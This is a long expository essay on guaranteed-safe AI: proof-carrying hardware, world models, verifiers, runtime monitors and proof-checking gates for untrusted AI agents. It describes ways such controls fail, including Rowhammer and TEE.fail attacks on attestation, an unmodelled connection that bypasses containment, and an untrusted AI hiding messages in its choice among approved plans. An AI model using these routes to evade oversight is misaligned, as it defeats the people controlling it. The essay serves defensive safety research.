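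A commenter on the list raised the danger of AI systems persuading people of things that are wrong, which is hard to write down in a specification. Checking for it would seem to need a full account of human values. Dalrymple answered that the only argument the planner could submit was a proof that its policy satisfies the specification. Because the model would leave human behaviour open, the search would have no detailed description of how people respond to language and so could not design propaganda. He conceded that someone could deliberately add such a description, but classed this as misuse, to be prevented by controlling access to computing power.

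Kolly and Segerie also asked who would pay for the plan. It needs AI systems close to human level to write the world model, so the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for a year or more, just when they were nearest to their goal. Dalrymple did not claim that his design could win a race. In *Threat Model* he asks only that a strategy leave a large enough group of well-informed decision-makers better off by their own standards. A company that sees a real chance of catastrophe even if it wins the race might prefer a joint project with an agreed share of the benefits. His fastest roadmap, which Kolly and Segerie reproduce, had the laboratories making a formal commitment in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028, with an international consortium by 2029. The argument holds only if the decision-makers already fear the race and nobody outside the coalition carries on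 alone.

Dalrymple described the architecture as closer to a research agenda than to an engineering plan, and gave it about a 30% chance of working in time. He had agreed early on that researchers should start with worlds far simpler than ours. One of the two people who wrote the 2023 explanation reviewed progress about two years later and found coalition-building ahead of expectations. The reviewer's main worry was that there were no prototypes, not even a toy version set in a video game.

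### From one architecture to a family

The 2024 paper kept the separate world model, specification and verifier, and the allowance for Knightian uncertainty, but applied them much more widely. Dalrymple had proposed one world model for one planetary project, whereas the paper covers a family of systems. The model for a water plant, for example, only has to describe the plant and whatever affects it.

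The definition of guaranteed-safe AI leaves out the aim of ending the acute risk period, the bargain among stakeholders and the shutdown timer. A controller with a valid guarantee may run for as long as its world model remains valid. In March 2024, Dalrymple noted on his original post that his plan for the UK programme Safeguarded AI had made most of the draft out of date, although he still considered the new plan an open agency architecture.

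## 2023: provable contracts and proof-checking hardware

Dalrymple's architecture relied on a coalition to keep everyone else from running dangerous AI. A proof can't do that by itself, because anyone with enough computing power can run a system that has no proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building AI chips, laboratory equipment and drones that would work only when they received a valid proof that their next action was allowed. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, later co-wrote the 2024 paper that named guaranteed-safe AI.

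Tegmark and Omohundro assumed that some AI systems would be hostile or would work for hostile people. They saw value in training models to behave well, but pointed out that anyone can download an open-source model and change its goals. The protection therefore had to hold regardless of the AI system's goals.

### Contracts in hardware

The proposal starts from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Such software comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical machines. A provable contract is a formal rule that secure hardware checks before allowing an action, and provably compliant hardware is hardware that operates under such a contract. They use "provably compliant system" for anything that provably meets a formal specification, whether hardware, software, people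 or a mixture.

Take a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. Suppose its contract forbids any DNA that shares 50 consecutive letters with a pathogen on an official list. A laboratory wants to install a new control program, which an AI system has written. The installation might go as follows:

1. The laboratory sends the synthesiser the program, a proof that the program will never make a forbidden stretch whatever anyone orders, and a digitally signed licence.
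2. The hardware checks the signature and the date on the licence.
3. A proof checker inside the hardware goes through the proof. It also confirms that the proof is about this program and the current list.
4. If everything is in order, the hardware unlocks the pumps and the program runs. Otherwise the pumps stay locked.

The proof is useful for the program, which has to handle every order that anyone might send. A single order would not need a proof. An order of 300 letters contains 251 stretches of 50, and the machine could compare each one with the list.

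A reader of the proposal asked what would stop someone from proving that a plane will fly into any building its owner chooses. Such a proof would be valid but would not unlock the plane, because the contract in the hardware determines which statement needs proving. Whoever writes the contracts therefore has a lot of power. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest "meta-contracts", which would set the rules for changing other contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

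The synthesiser's guarantee covers only the pathogens on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise mention synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". People disagree about whether anyone could model how an unfamiliar sequence would affect the human body. Omohundro expected the first contracts to be digital versions of rules that people already follow, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

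### How the layers depend on each other

The proof about the control program assumes that no other program can operate the pumps. The operating system has to ensure this, and a proof that it does assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as specified. A proof about the processor assumes that its circuits switch correctly and that the memory returns what the processor stored there. All of these proofs also assume that nobody has physically bypassed the computer, for example by opening the case and connecting the pumps to a battery.

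Each proof thus depends on the layer below, just as the proof about the water tank depended on the maximum inflow. Parts of this stack already exist. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, an operating system kernel that people wrote and proved correct with "gargantuan effort", and they expect AI to make such work fast and cheap. They compare the contract to a law of physics, because software on compliant hardware could no more break it than a person could build a perpetual motion machine.

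### Chips that expire and sensors that erase keys

The same mechanism could limit AI chips by time and place. A chip with a trustworthy clock could block a program after its expiry date, and one with a trustworthy satellite positioning module could work only inside an approved region. A third proposal, which Tegmark and Omohundro credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, is a "crypto drip". The chip needs a steady supply of digital tokens, which a regulator issues to approved projects. If each token lasts an hour, the regulator can shut down every dependent system within an hour by issuing no more.

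The shutdown needs no cooperation from the AI system, whereas the robot in the off-switch game leaves the switch alone only if it is unsure enough of its plan. But the shutdown works only if the system cannot forge tokens, steal them or persuade the regulator to issue more.

An attacker with tools might try to read the secret keys that make a device trustworthy. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want sensors that detect tampering and immediately erase the keys, an existing technique called zeroisation. In a laboratory, the same signal could destroy dangerous biological material. They acknowledge that vandals could disable a device by setting off its sensors on purpose.

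A single plan could face several such checks. In the paper's main example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips running it, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof, so the attackers would have to defeat every check. This works only if the attackers cannot get uncontrolled chips, synthesisers or drones, so the paper calls for global standards.

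### Turning networks into programs

The most capable AI systems would be hard to run on chips that accept only proven programs, because these systems are neural networks and nobody knows how to prove much about large ones. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but they expect that powerful systems in use will generally not be neural networks. A network would learn how to do a task, and other AI systems would then rewrite what it had learned as ordinary code with a proof.

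They argue that the rewritten program need not be slower or less capable. Networks are good at learning because a small change in their parameters produces a small change in their output, so training can improve them step by step. A search through all possible programs has no such gradient. Once training has found a good method, however, conventional code can carry it out just as well.

The paper suggests two ways to obtain the code. A language model could write it directly, much as a physicist can write down the law by which objects fall. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI system might need human-level intelligence to explain all its knowledge this way, in which case the method would arrive too late. Alternatively, the code could be extracted from a trained network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. As a test, they propose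 training a network to sort lists and having an automatic tool recover the sorting method from the network alone.

Sorting is a convenient case because its specification is short. The output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. Recognising a dog has no such specification, and Seshia and colleagues had already raised the same problem about recognising humans. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that the best available definition of "contains a dog" is whatever a trained network computes. A tool might still translate that network into readable code, but there would be no independent specification to prove the code against. Designers would have to specify the behaviour of the whole machine instead.

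Training is also a problem. *Provably Safe AI*, a 2023 review of the proposal on the blog Bayesian Investor, points out that training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it. If advanced chips run only proven programs, it is hard to see how anyone could train the next network on them. One answer would be to prove instead that the training software lets nothing out of the training run except through the verification step. According to the review, this would probably not be easy, and developers would lose the chance to test an unproven network to find out why its proof had failed.

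### Is it the only path?

The paper's title calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The text makes a slightly weaker claim, that it is "likely the only way" to avoid existential risk. The argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in everything those axioms describe. A computer has a finite number of states. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find.

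This is right in principle for a fully described finite machine, since someone could check every state. But checking them all is impractical, because a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the system is unsafe.

Even if a violation exists, an attacker may be unable to find it. "Nobody can log in without the key" is false of any machine with a 128-bit key, because an attacker might guess the key. At a billion guesses a second for a century, the chance of success is about one in 10²⁰. It would make sense to prove a limit on that probability instead, and the paper lists such proofs among its open problems. Even then, common digital signatures are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, which mathematicians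 believe but have not proved.

The *Provably Safe AI* review adds that people may ask for a stricter property than they need, in which case the lack of a proof doesn't mean the system is dangerous.

Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument for insisting on proofs that people can check. They concede that a world might happen to be safe without such proofs, but people would then have to judge safety from evidence, and a clever adversary can fake evidence but not a valid proof. This is a strong reason to prefer proofs wherever they are available, though it shows only that other approaches offer less than certainty, not that they all fail. The reviewer gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the whole world agreed to require it.

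### Memory that changes by itself

Omohundro wrote in a comment on the review that mathematical proof and the laws of physics are the only two absolute guarantees people have. But the hardware also depends on how particular chips behave when someone abuses them.

Main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge that slowly leaks away, so the computer rewrites every row of memory, typically every 64 milliseconds. Berger and Naseredini's *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* explains the effect known as Rowhammer, in which a program accesses one row so often between rewrites that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge and a stored bit flips. Suppose the synthesiser's memory holds a bit that means "pumps locked", and a proof shows that no instruction changes it without a valid licence. Rowhammer could flip the bit without any instruction touching it.

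Ordinary software, including code in a web page, can cause such flips. *HammerSim* (2026), which presents a tool for simulating the effect, reports that it takes fewer accesses to trigger as memory becomes denser, and that normal workloads have triggered it by accident. The title of Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) indicates that AI hardware is also vulnerable.

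In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on trusted execution environments, the closest commercial technology to the hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro want. These environments encrypt a program's data in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it, and they produce attestations, which are signed statements about what the computer is running. The 2023 paper cited Intel's version, SGX, as an example of existing secure hardware.

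The attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, use a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, which lets an attacker exploit the patterns without breaking the encryption itself. The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers used TEE.fail to extract private signing keys, and SecurityWeek reported that the attack also undermined attestation on Nvidia's AI chips.

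All three attacks require physical access, and The Hacker News knew of no use of TEE.fail outside research. *TEE Anchor* notes that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack, but KU Leuven (2025), the university behind Battering RAM, warned that maintenance staff or a government could carry out that attack without leaving a trace. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks are outside the scope of its products' protections, and AMD took the same position. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) replies that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address. The reply clearly holds for chips that enforce rules on their owner, who can open the case at any time.

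### Detecting and modelling the tampering

Tegmark and Omohundro had anticipated physical attacks. Their list of open problems includes a formal model of tamper detection, with sensors for temperature, pressure, radiation, acceleration and electromagnetic fields. They would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack. Partial versions of this have existed for decades. In the lecture slides *Reliability Solutions + Rowhammer Mitigations*, Deutsch (2025) gives the example of the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant security processor that met the top level of a US government standard. Deutsch also warns that a dedicated attacker can still get into a chip.

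The 2025 attacks exploited a design choice that manufacturers could reverse. *TEE Anchor* points out that an earlier consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack because its encryption changed with every write. A sealed case around the processor and its memory would also have forced the attackers to get past its sensors before inserting anything.

Berger and Naseredini model a physical flaw in which every memory access may flip bits within a certain distance, with any probability. They prove, with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean, that a program still behaves correctly if everything it uses is far enough apart in memory. For example, if disturbances reach two rows, it is enough to leave two unused rows between each used row and the next, though two-thirds of the memory then stays empty.

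The theorem replaces the false assumption that memory never changes by itself with the weaker assumption that bit flips occur no more than two rows away. Engineers have to measure that distance, and attackers have already found ways to reach past the immediate neighbours. Proofs about hardware therefore provide strong guarantees only against attacks that someone has thought to include. The 2023 paper calls only for "extremely high confidence" in sensors, which is a more realistic aim than mathematical certainty.

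### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, gives the most detailed later design. Dalrymple, who devised the original concept, co-wrote it. The design puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that can inspect everything going in and out. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

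Most of the proposed uses concern facts about a computation. Suppose a treaty requires governments to approve any training run of more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ operations to a model, and their guarantee processors sign receipts for these amounts. Another processor adds the amounts to get 9 × 10²⁴ and issues a statement that the total was below 10²⁵. A foreign inspector can verify the statement without learning the exact figure or anything else about the model. If the receipts for all workloads account for a data centre's entire capacity, they also show that no secret training run took place there.

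The chips could also enforce rules, such as a limit on where they operate. Dalrymple originally wanted them to enforce an internationally agreed set of rules on their own, without reporting to any authority. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Many safety properties are not yet defined precisely enough for a chip to check. Nobody could justify trusting the devices completely before they had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit and would need a register of who owns each chip and where it is.

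By mid-2025 this was still a design, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) called the devices "conceptual hardware modules". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers cheaper options, including retrofits and replacing the guarantee processor with a modified network card. Petrie and colleagues expected early versions to build on the attestation features of existing chips. TEE.fail undermined those features six months later, so the locks, seals and cameras they also suggested for early systems are now more important.

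Even with a perfect enclosure, a chip could record that it searched a piece of software for security flaws but could not determine whether its owner intended to repair or exploit them.

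## May 2024: how world model, specification and verifier combine

By late 2023 several researchers had, more or less independently, designed AI systems around machine-checked guarantees. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Ben Goldhaber recalls that Dalrymple, Tegmark, the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and others met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November and realised how similar their agendas had become. Goldhaber worked at FAR AI, which helps start new lines of safety research. He and his co-author Nora Ammann advanced the idea through a series of workshops, and the 17-author position paper appeared in May 2024.

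Ammann told the podcast that the authors shared an architecture but had different views on how to build it. She thought many of them also wanted more from safety methods than purely empirical work could deliver. The paper therefore needed a definition broad enough for all of them.

### The definition in words

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one whose quantitative safety guarantee comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Designers may use a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and they have the same choice for specifications.

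The choice between a set of world models and a distribution over them can decide whether a system passes. A guarantee over a set has to hold for the worst model in it, as with the chance of a solvent spill at the water plant. A distribution lets the engineers average the risk across models, which is reasonable only if they can defend the probability they give each one.

The guarantee may be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, a limit on the probability that it does, or one of several weaker kinds that the paper ranks.

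When the podcast's host raised the question of whether current AI systems have world models, Ammann replied that people should think of the world model in this framework as separate from the AI system. A neural network that runs a pump may have learned an internal representation of the pump, or it may only have learned which responses scored well in training. Verification does not depend on which is true, because the verifier uses a separate model that people can inspect. People also write the specification in that model's terms.

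### The definition in symbols

An appendix to the paper restates the definition mathematically. In slightly simplified notation, a guaranteed-safe AI system is a tuple (an ordered list) of four parts:

(π, W, φ, V).

The table explains these symbols and the ones they depend on, using a pumping station that has to run for 100 steps.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | "Working" and "failed" |
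| A | The actions open to the system | Run with the backup pump ready, or run without it |
| Δ(S) | All probability distributions over the states | Every way of dividing 100% between "working" and "failed" |
| π | The policy | Always keep the backup ready |
| W | The world model, which maps a state and an action to a set of distributions over the next state | The range of failure probabilities for each action |
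| φ | The safety specification, which gives a value from 0 to 1 | 1 if the station works for all 100 steps, otherwise 0 |
| V | The verifier | A program that calculates the worst possible risk |

The world model carries most of the mathematical novelty. An ordinary probabilistic model would map each state and action to one distribution, whereas W maps them to a set:

W : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(S)),

where 𝒫 means "all sets of". If the set has only one member, W makes an ordinary probabilistic prediction. If it contains every distribution over "working" and "failed", W leaves the outcome completely open, which is nondeterminism. Most engineering knowledge falls between these extremes. The engineers may know that the chance of a fault lies between two figures, without knowing where, and the actual chance may drift between the two from one step to the next.

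The specification can take values between 0 and 1 because some requirements are matters of degree. For instance, operators might give 0.9 to a day on which the water pressure dropped briefly. If φ takes only the values 0 and 1, with 1 meaning success, its average value is simply the probability of success. The operators' limit can then be written as

E[φ] ≥ 1 − ε for every choice of distributions that W allows,

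where E[φ] is the average value of φ when the policy π runs, and ε is the largest risk they will accept.

A verifier may need a long time to find the tightest possible bound. An anytime verifier lets users stop it at any moment and get the best estimate so far. For the pumping station, it might first report that the worst-case risk lies between 0 and 0.18, and later, after accounting for the backup, between 0 and 0.002. Each range should lie inside the previous one. The paper's footnote on anytime verifiers has the ranges widen over time, which is presumably a mistake, because more computation would then make the answer less informative.

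### A pump with a backup

Suppose the main pump develops a fault with a probability of 0.001 to 0.002 per step, and the backup fails to take over in at most 1% of faults. The station fails only if both pumps do. The operators will accept a risk of 0.005 over 100 steps. For the policy that keeps the backup ready, the verifier can reason as follows:

1. The chance of a fault in any step is at most 0.002, and the backup fails in at most 1% of those cases. The station therefore fails with probability at most 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002 per step.
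2. The chance that it works for all 100 steps is at least (1 − 0.00002)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.998.
3. The risk is therefore at most about 0.002. This is below 0.005, so the verifier accepts the policy.

A policy that runs without the backup can fail with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.18, so the verifier rejects it. Better measurements of the pump would not make this policy acceptable, because even at the lowest fault rate in the model, 0.001, the risk is about 0.095, which is 19 times the limit.

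With a limit of 0.15, the verifier would still reject the policy, but only because the policy would break the limit at the higher fault rate. It would meet the limit at the lower rate, so the engineers might get the policy approved by measuring the pump's fault rate more precisely. A useful verifier would report both ends of the range, because engineers can't tell from a rejection alone whether they need a new design or more data.

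The certificate can be simpler than the calculation. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a checker only has to confirm that 100 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.002, and that this is below 0.005. This limit holds whether or not failures in different steps are independent.

The engineers still have to justify the figures they put in. Supporting the backup's 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 test starts without a failure (by the 3/n rule), and 99.9% confidence takes about 690. The test starts must also resemble real faults. If one fault in ten is a power cut that also stops the backup, the station's risk over 100 steps rises to about 0.02, four times the limit.

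### Claims about outcomes

Many proofs about software concern only the relation between a program's inputs and its outputs. An engineer might prove, for example, that the water plant's controller never orders a chlorine dose above 5 milligrams per litre, whatever its sensors read. This proof requires only the program's code, but it does not show that the water is safe to drink. Suppose the operators want between 1 and 3 milligrams per litre to remain in the water. A dose of 5 leaves 1 if dirt in the river uses up 4, but it leaves all 5 if the river is clean. A proof that the remaining chlorine stays within the operators' range therefore has to include a description of the river.

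Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish claims about inputs and outputs from claims about inputs and outcomes. The world model connects outputs to outcomes. Some safety rules need very little world modelling, such as a rule that a DNA synthesiser must never make any sequence on a given list, which is about the machine's output. A rule that nobody may fall ill because of what the machine makes is about outcomes, and proving that it holds would require a model of biology and of what customers do with their orders.

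Engineers proved things about outcomes long before 2024. Seshia and colleagues had already included a model of the environment in their account of ordinary verification, and the water tank proof is about the physical water level. The 2024 definition makes such a model part of every guarantee and allows more kinds of uncertainty in it than conventional verification tools usually handle. This is hard for AI systems that do many different things, because the model has to cover the consequences of all of them.

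Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, treat the step from outputs to outcomes as a separate problem. In their system, an AI agent must supply a proof before each use of a tool, such as one for booking hotels or sending documents. In their main example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a three-night trip for a family with an agreed budget of 2,000 euros. The proofs show that the agent's recorded commitments never exceed this amount. The family's actual bill stays within the budget only if the booking tool actually caps what the hotel can charge, including fees. Ciliberto and colleagues list such conditions separately and want a particular party to be responsible for each one.

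### Monitors and backup controllers

A world model that is accurate on most days can still be wrong on a few, so the 2024 paper calls for runtime monitors and backup controllers.

The water tank shows what a monitor and a backup controller can achieve. In a storm that brings 3 metres a minute, the level rises by 1 metre a minute even with the drain open, so a tank standing at 9 metres overflows after one minute. Suppose a gauge upstream gives nine minutes' warning, and a backup controller opens the drain at once. The level falls by at least 1 metre a minute, so the tank is empty when the storm arrives. It then takes ten minutes to fill, which means it survives any storm shorter than that. This guarantee is weaker than the original, which covered any length of time, but it holds in conditions the original left out.

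A monitor has to be fast as well as accurate. At the pumping station, a monitor could check that the backup's battery is charged and switch the town to stored water if it is not. While the battery is flat and undetected, the station's risk is 0.002 per step instead of 0.00002. One such step brings the total risk over 100 steps to about 0.004, which is within the limit of 0.005, but two bring it to about 0.006. The monitor therefore has to detect a flat battery within one step, even if the stored water carries no risk. If it also raises a false alarm once in every thousand steps, there is nearly a 10% chance that it will interrupt a run of 100 steps unnecessarily.

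The backup controller needs its own proof, because it may have to take over at a bad moment. A car's backup might stop safely from 10 metres a second on a dry road but not from 30 on ice. The main controller has to keep the car within the conditions that the backup can handle, and the monitor has to trigger the switch before the car leaves them. The backup only has to avoid harm for a short time, so it can be very simple, and engineers may be able to verify it even if they could never verify the main controller.

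### Why the generator need not be trusted

The same arrangement lets people use a controller they know nothing about. Suppose an AI system of unknown origin controls the drain of the water tank through a small gate program. At or below 8 metres, the gate passes every command to the valve, because the level can reach at most 9 metres a minute later. Above 8 metres, the gate opens the drain whatever the AI system orders. The original proof then applies to the gate and doesn't depend on the AI system, which could not make the tank overflow whether it was brilliant, broken or hostile.

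*Containment Verification* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI software. Its proof covers the software between the AI's requests and the outside world, and holds for any action of the right type that the AI requests, at any moment. It therefore holds without having to trust the AI model, its training, its prompts or how it chooses actions.

A gate can also require a proof for each output. Tegmark and Omohundro applied this idea to programs, and Proof-Carrying Contracts extends it to single actions. The agent runs inside a sealed software environment called the Airlock. Before each action, the Airlock uses the contract, the tool descriptions and the information the agent can see to determine what the agent must prove. It performs the action only if a small checker accepts the agent's proof. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a variant in which the certificate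 is short and can hide private data, so the recipient doesn't have to repeat the agent's computation or see all its inputs.

In the travel example, the contract requires every hotel the agent books to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the booking. The agent requests a rating, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then books another hotel, rated 8, for 900 euros. Later it reads an email that tells it to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks this too. The Airlock only checks for a valid proof, so it doesn't have to recognise a conflict of interest or a malicious message.

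Checking actions one at a time means designers don't have to work out every dangerous situation in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that it is easy to name a crash as an unsafe state but much harder to list all the situations in which braking or steering could lead to one. However, refusing an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. When the Airlock refuses a booking, the family is no worse off and the agent can try again. But a moving car keeps moving if a gate refuses a command, so the gate needs a verified backup action ready.

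Verifying a whole policy once avoids this delay, but the policy then can't change. If a network continues to learn after verification, the certificate no longer applies to it. Operators also have to make sure they install the same file the verifier examined.

### What people still have to trust

The 2024 design depends more on the parts outside the generator, which are the world model (whose errors became the main point of dispute), the specification, the checker and the hardware that runs it. *Containment Verification* gives an unusually exact list of what people have to trust in its own case: the rules enforced at the boundary, the definitions that link the abstract model to the real program, the verification tool and its compiler, and a small piece of connecting code. They also have to trust that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface that the model describes. If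 the AI system had a network connection that the model left out, the proof would still be valid, but the system could use that connection to bypass everything the proof covers.

The Airlock's users have a similar list. They confirm which software it is running by remote attestation, a kind of signed statement that physical attacks such as TEE.fail have undermined on commercial chips. Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host an Airlock, but until the hardware improves, a family would be wise to avoid one hosted by the travel agency, which would have physical access to the chip.

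Their contract replaces trust in the agent that makes the booking with trust in the AI model that rates the hotels. No formula defines a good hotel, so both parties agree on a model and a prompt to rate hotels from photographs and reviews, and they treat its rating as the truth. The proof that a hotel has a rating of at least 7 is beyond doubt, but a hotel with flattering photographs might get an 8 that it does not deserve.

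Even if all of these parts work, the generator can still choose among the outputs that pass. The gate at the water tank prevents overflow, but an AI system could leave the town without water by keeping the drain open constantly. In the travel example, suppose two hotels are both rated 8, but one costs 600 euros and the other 900. The Airlock would accept either as long as the total stays within the budget, so the agency's agent could book the more expensive one for its commission. A stricter contract could require the cheapest qualifying hotel, but that would mean more work for whoever writes the contract and for the agent that has to prove the booking meets it.

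The choice can also carry information. If 1,000 pumping schedules all meet the specification, picking one each day conveys about 10 bits, and a month of schedules conveys about 300, enough for a message of 37 characters. An untrusted AI system could use this to communicate with someone outside. Dalrymple's earlier proposal to penalise complicated policies would leave less room for such messages. People could also ask several unrelated AI systems for plans and choose among those that pass, much as Drexler suggested, so that no single system decides. Both measures would reduce the generator's influence but not remove it.

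### Reading the model instead of the policy

Dalrymple and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability with their own approach, in which people need to understand the world model but the AI system that does the work may remain uninterpretable.

This has a clear advantage for the pumping station, whose world model consists of three figures: the lowest and highest chance of a fault, and the backup's failure rate. The policy might be a network with millions of parameters. Even if engineers understood exactly why the network switches pumps when it does, they would still need those three figures to calculate how often the station fails. They can also reuse the world model after retraining the network, whereas an interpretation of the old network may no longer apply. Ciliberto and colleagues similarly note that people have to justify the assumptions of their Airlock only once, before anyone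 has chosen an agent.

Interpretability could still help with some of the remaining problems, for example by showing engineers why a proof failed or revealing that an AI system picks its schedules according to a code. Sometimes, too, the surroundings are harder to describe than the policy. Anyone can read the policy of a program that sends every customer the same advertisement, but it may be impossible to write a model of how a million people will react to that advertisement.

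## The graded levels of assurance in the 2024 paper

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component separately, with world models ranging from level 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. This allows for differences in how strong a guarantee can be. Three figures are enough to calculate a pumping station's risk, but no one can describe a million customers that well, so a guarantee about the station can be much stronger than one about the customers.

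### World models

The scale for world models ranks approaches by how much safety they would provide if someone implemented them successfully.

| Level | World model | Example at a water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | A network learns from old records how much chlorine to add |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A second network predicts tomorrow's water quality, and nobody can read how |
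| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against models of their own | The generator proposes many accounts of how rain, dirt and chlorine interact, and hydrologists check that it gives enough weight to the published ones |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Chemists and hydrologists read and approve every equation |
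| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A proof derives limits on flow and chlorine decay from physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | The controller never orders more than 5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, whatever its sensors read |

The paper's chart of these approaches uses green for those that count as guaranteed-safe AI and red for those that cannot provide high-assurance quantitative guarantees. Yellow marks approaches that come close, or that may qualify depending on details nobody has specified yet. By this standard, level 0 cannot qualify, because there is no model from which to derive a guarantee. A verifier could calculate a risk using a level 1 simulator, but nobody could say how that figure relates to the real plant. Level 2 is a borderline case, because whether it qualifies depends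 largely on how thoroughly people test the generator.

For most systems, the most important step is from a black-box simulator to an audited causal model. Suppose the plant has a reserve intake, which its operators have always opened when the river was dirty. A simulator trained on the plant's records may predict that opening the intake makes the water dirtier, and a controller verified against this simulator might keep the intake shut when the town needs it. A causal model must specify which causes the other, so a hydrologist who reads it can see that it has cause and effect reversed.

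Level 2 is only a partial solution. Suppose the generator gives a published model of the river a 5% probability and divides the other 95% among its own models. The controller's annual risk is 0.01 under the published model and 0.0001 under the others. The average is about 0.0006, which meets a limit of 0.001 even though the risk under the published model is ten times that limit. Whether 5% is enough weight is a matter of judgement. The engineers could avoid the problem by using a set of models instead of a distribution.

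A model's level depends partly on how much people audit it. Language models could write causal models as readable programs, for example, and Dalrymple and colleagues would place these at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on the audit.

### Sound abstraction

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that leaves out no behaviour of the detailed one, so safety proved in the simplified model carries over. The paper defines it with this formula:

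f ⨟ a ⪯ a ⨟ g.

Here f takes the detailed world one step forward, g does the same for the simplified model, and a gives the simplified states that can stand for a given detailed state. The sign ⨟ means "and then", and ⪯ can be read as "allows nothing beyond". The formula compares two routes: taking a step in the detailed world and then simplifying the result, or simplifying first and then taking a step in the simplified model. The abstraction is sound if the second route allows every outcome of the first.

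The water tank from earlier can be simplified to three states: "low" (up to 8 metres), "high" (above 8 and up to 9) and "over" (above 9). By the two inequalities in the earlier proof, low can lead to low or high, and high always leads back to low. If the real tank stands at 7.6 metres and 0.7 metres flow in, it ends the minute at 8.3, which is high, and the simplified model allows this. An engineer who noticed that the level rarely changes much might have let low lead only to low. That model would usually be right, but it would be unsound because it rules out the move from low to high, which the real tank can make.

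In the sound version, no sequence of steps leads from low or high to over, so the real tank never rises above 9 metres either. (Because the model leaves open whether low leads to low or high, g has to return a set of possibilities here. The formula in the paper gives it a single probability distribution, although the paper's main definition of a world model uses sets.)

A simplified model can fail to rule out impossible outcomes. A tank at 3 metres cannot pass 8 metres within a minute, but the simplified model records only that the tank is low, so it allows this. In formal methods, such a model is called sound because everything it implies is true, but incomplete because some true things no longer follow from it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the 2024 paper's co-authors, argues that safety mainly requires soundness. A model that puts a temperature below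 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, which is enough for an engineer if the equipment is safe up to 50.

The same reply describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, and the developers modelled it by adding three springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The springs had no certified limit on their error, however, so the abstraction is useful but not sound. According to the reply, a runtime monitor could compare the real ball with the simulated one and switch to a backup controller if they diverged.

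Level 4 requires a sound abstraction of physics. Physics is unfinished, but Dalrymple and colleagues think current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and quantum gravity, for example, seems irrelevant to present AI systems. The specification would also have to require that the system never leaves those domains. The computation would be immense, but engineers could reduce it by stacking approximate models, as scientists do when they describe a fluid in terms of molecules and the molecules in terms of atoms.

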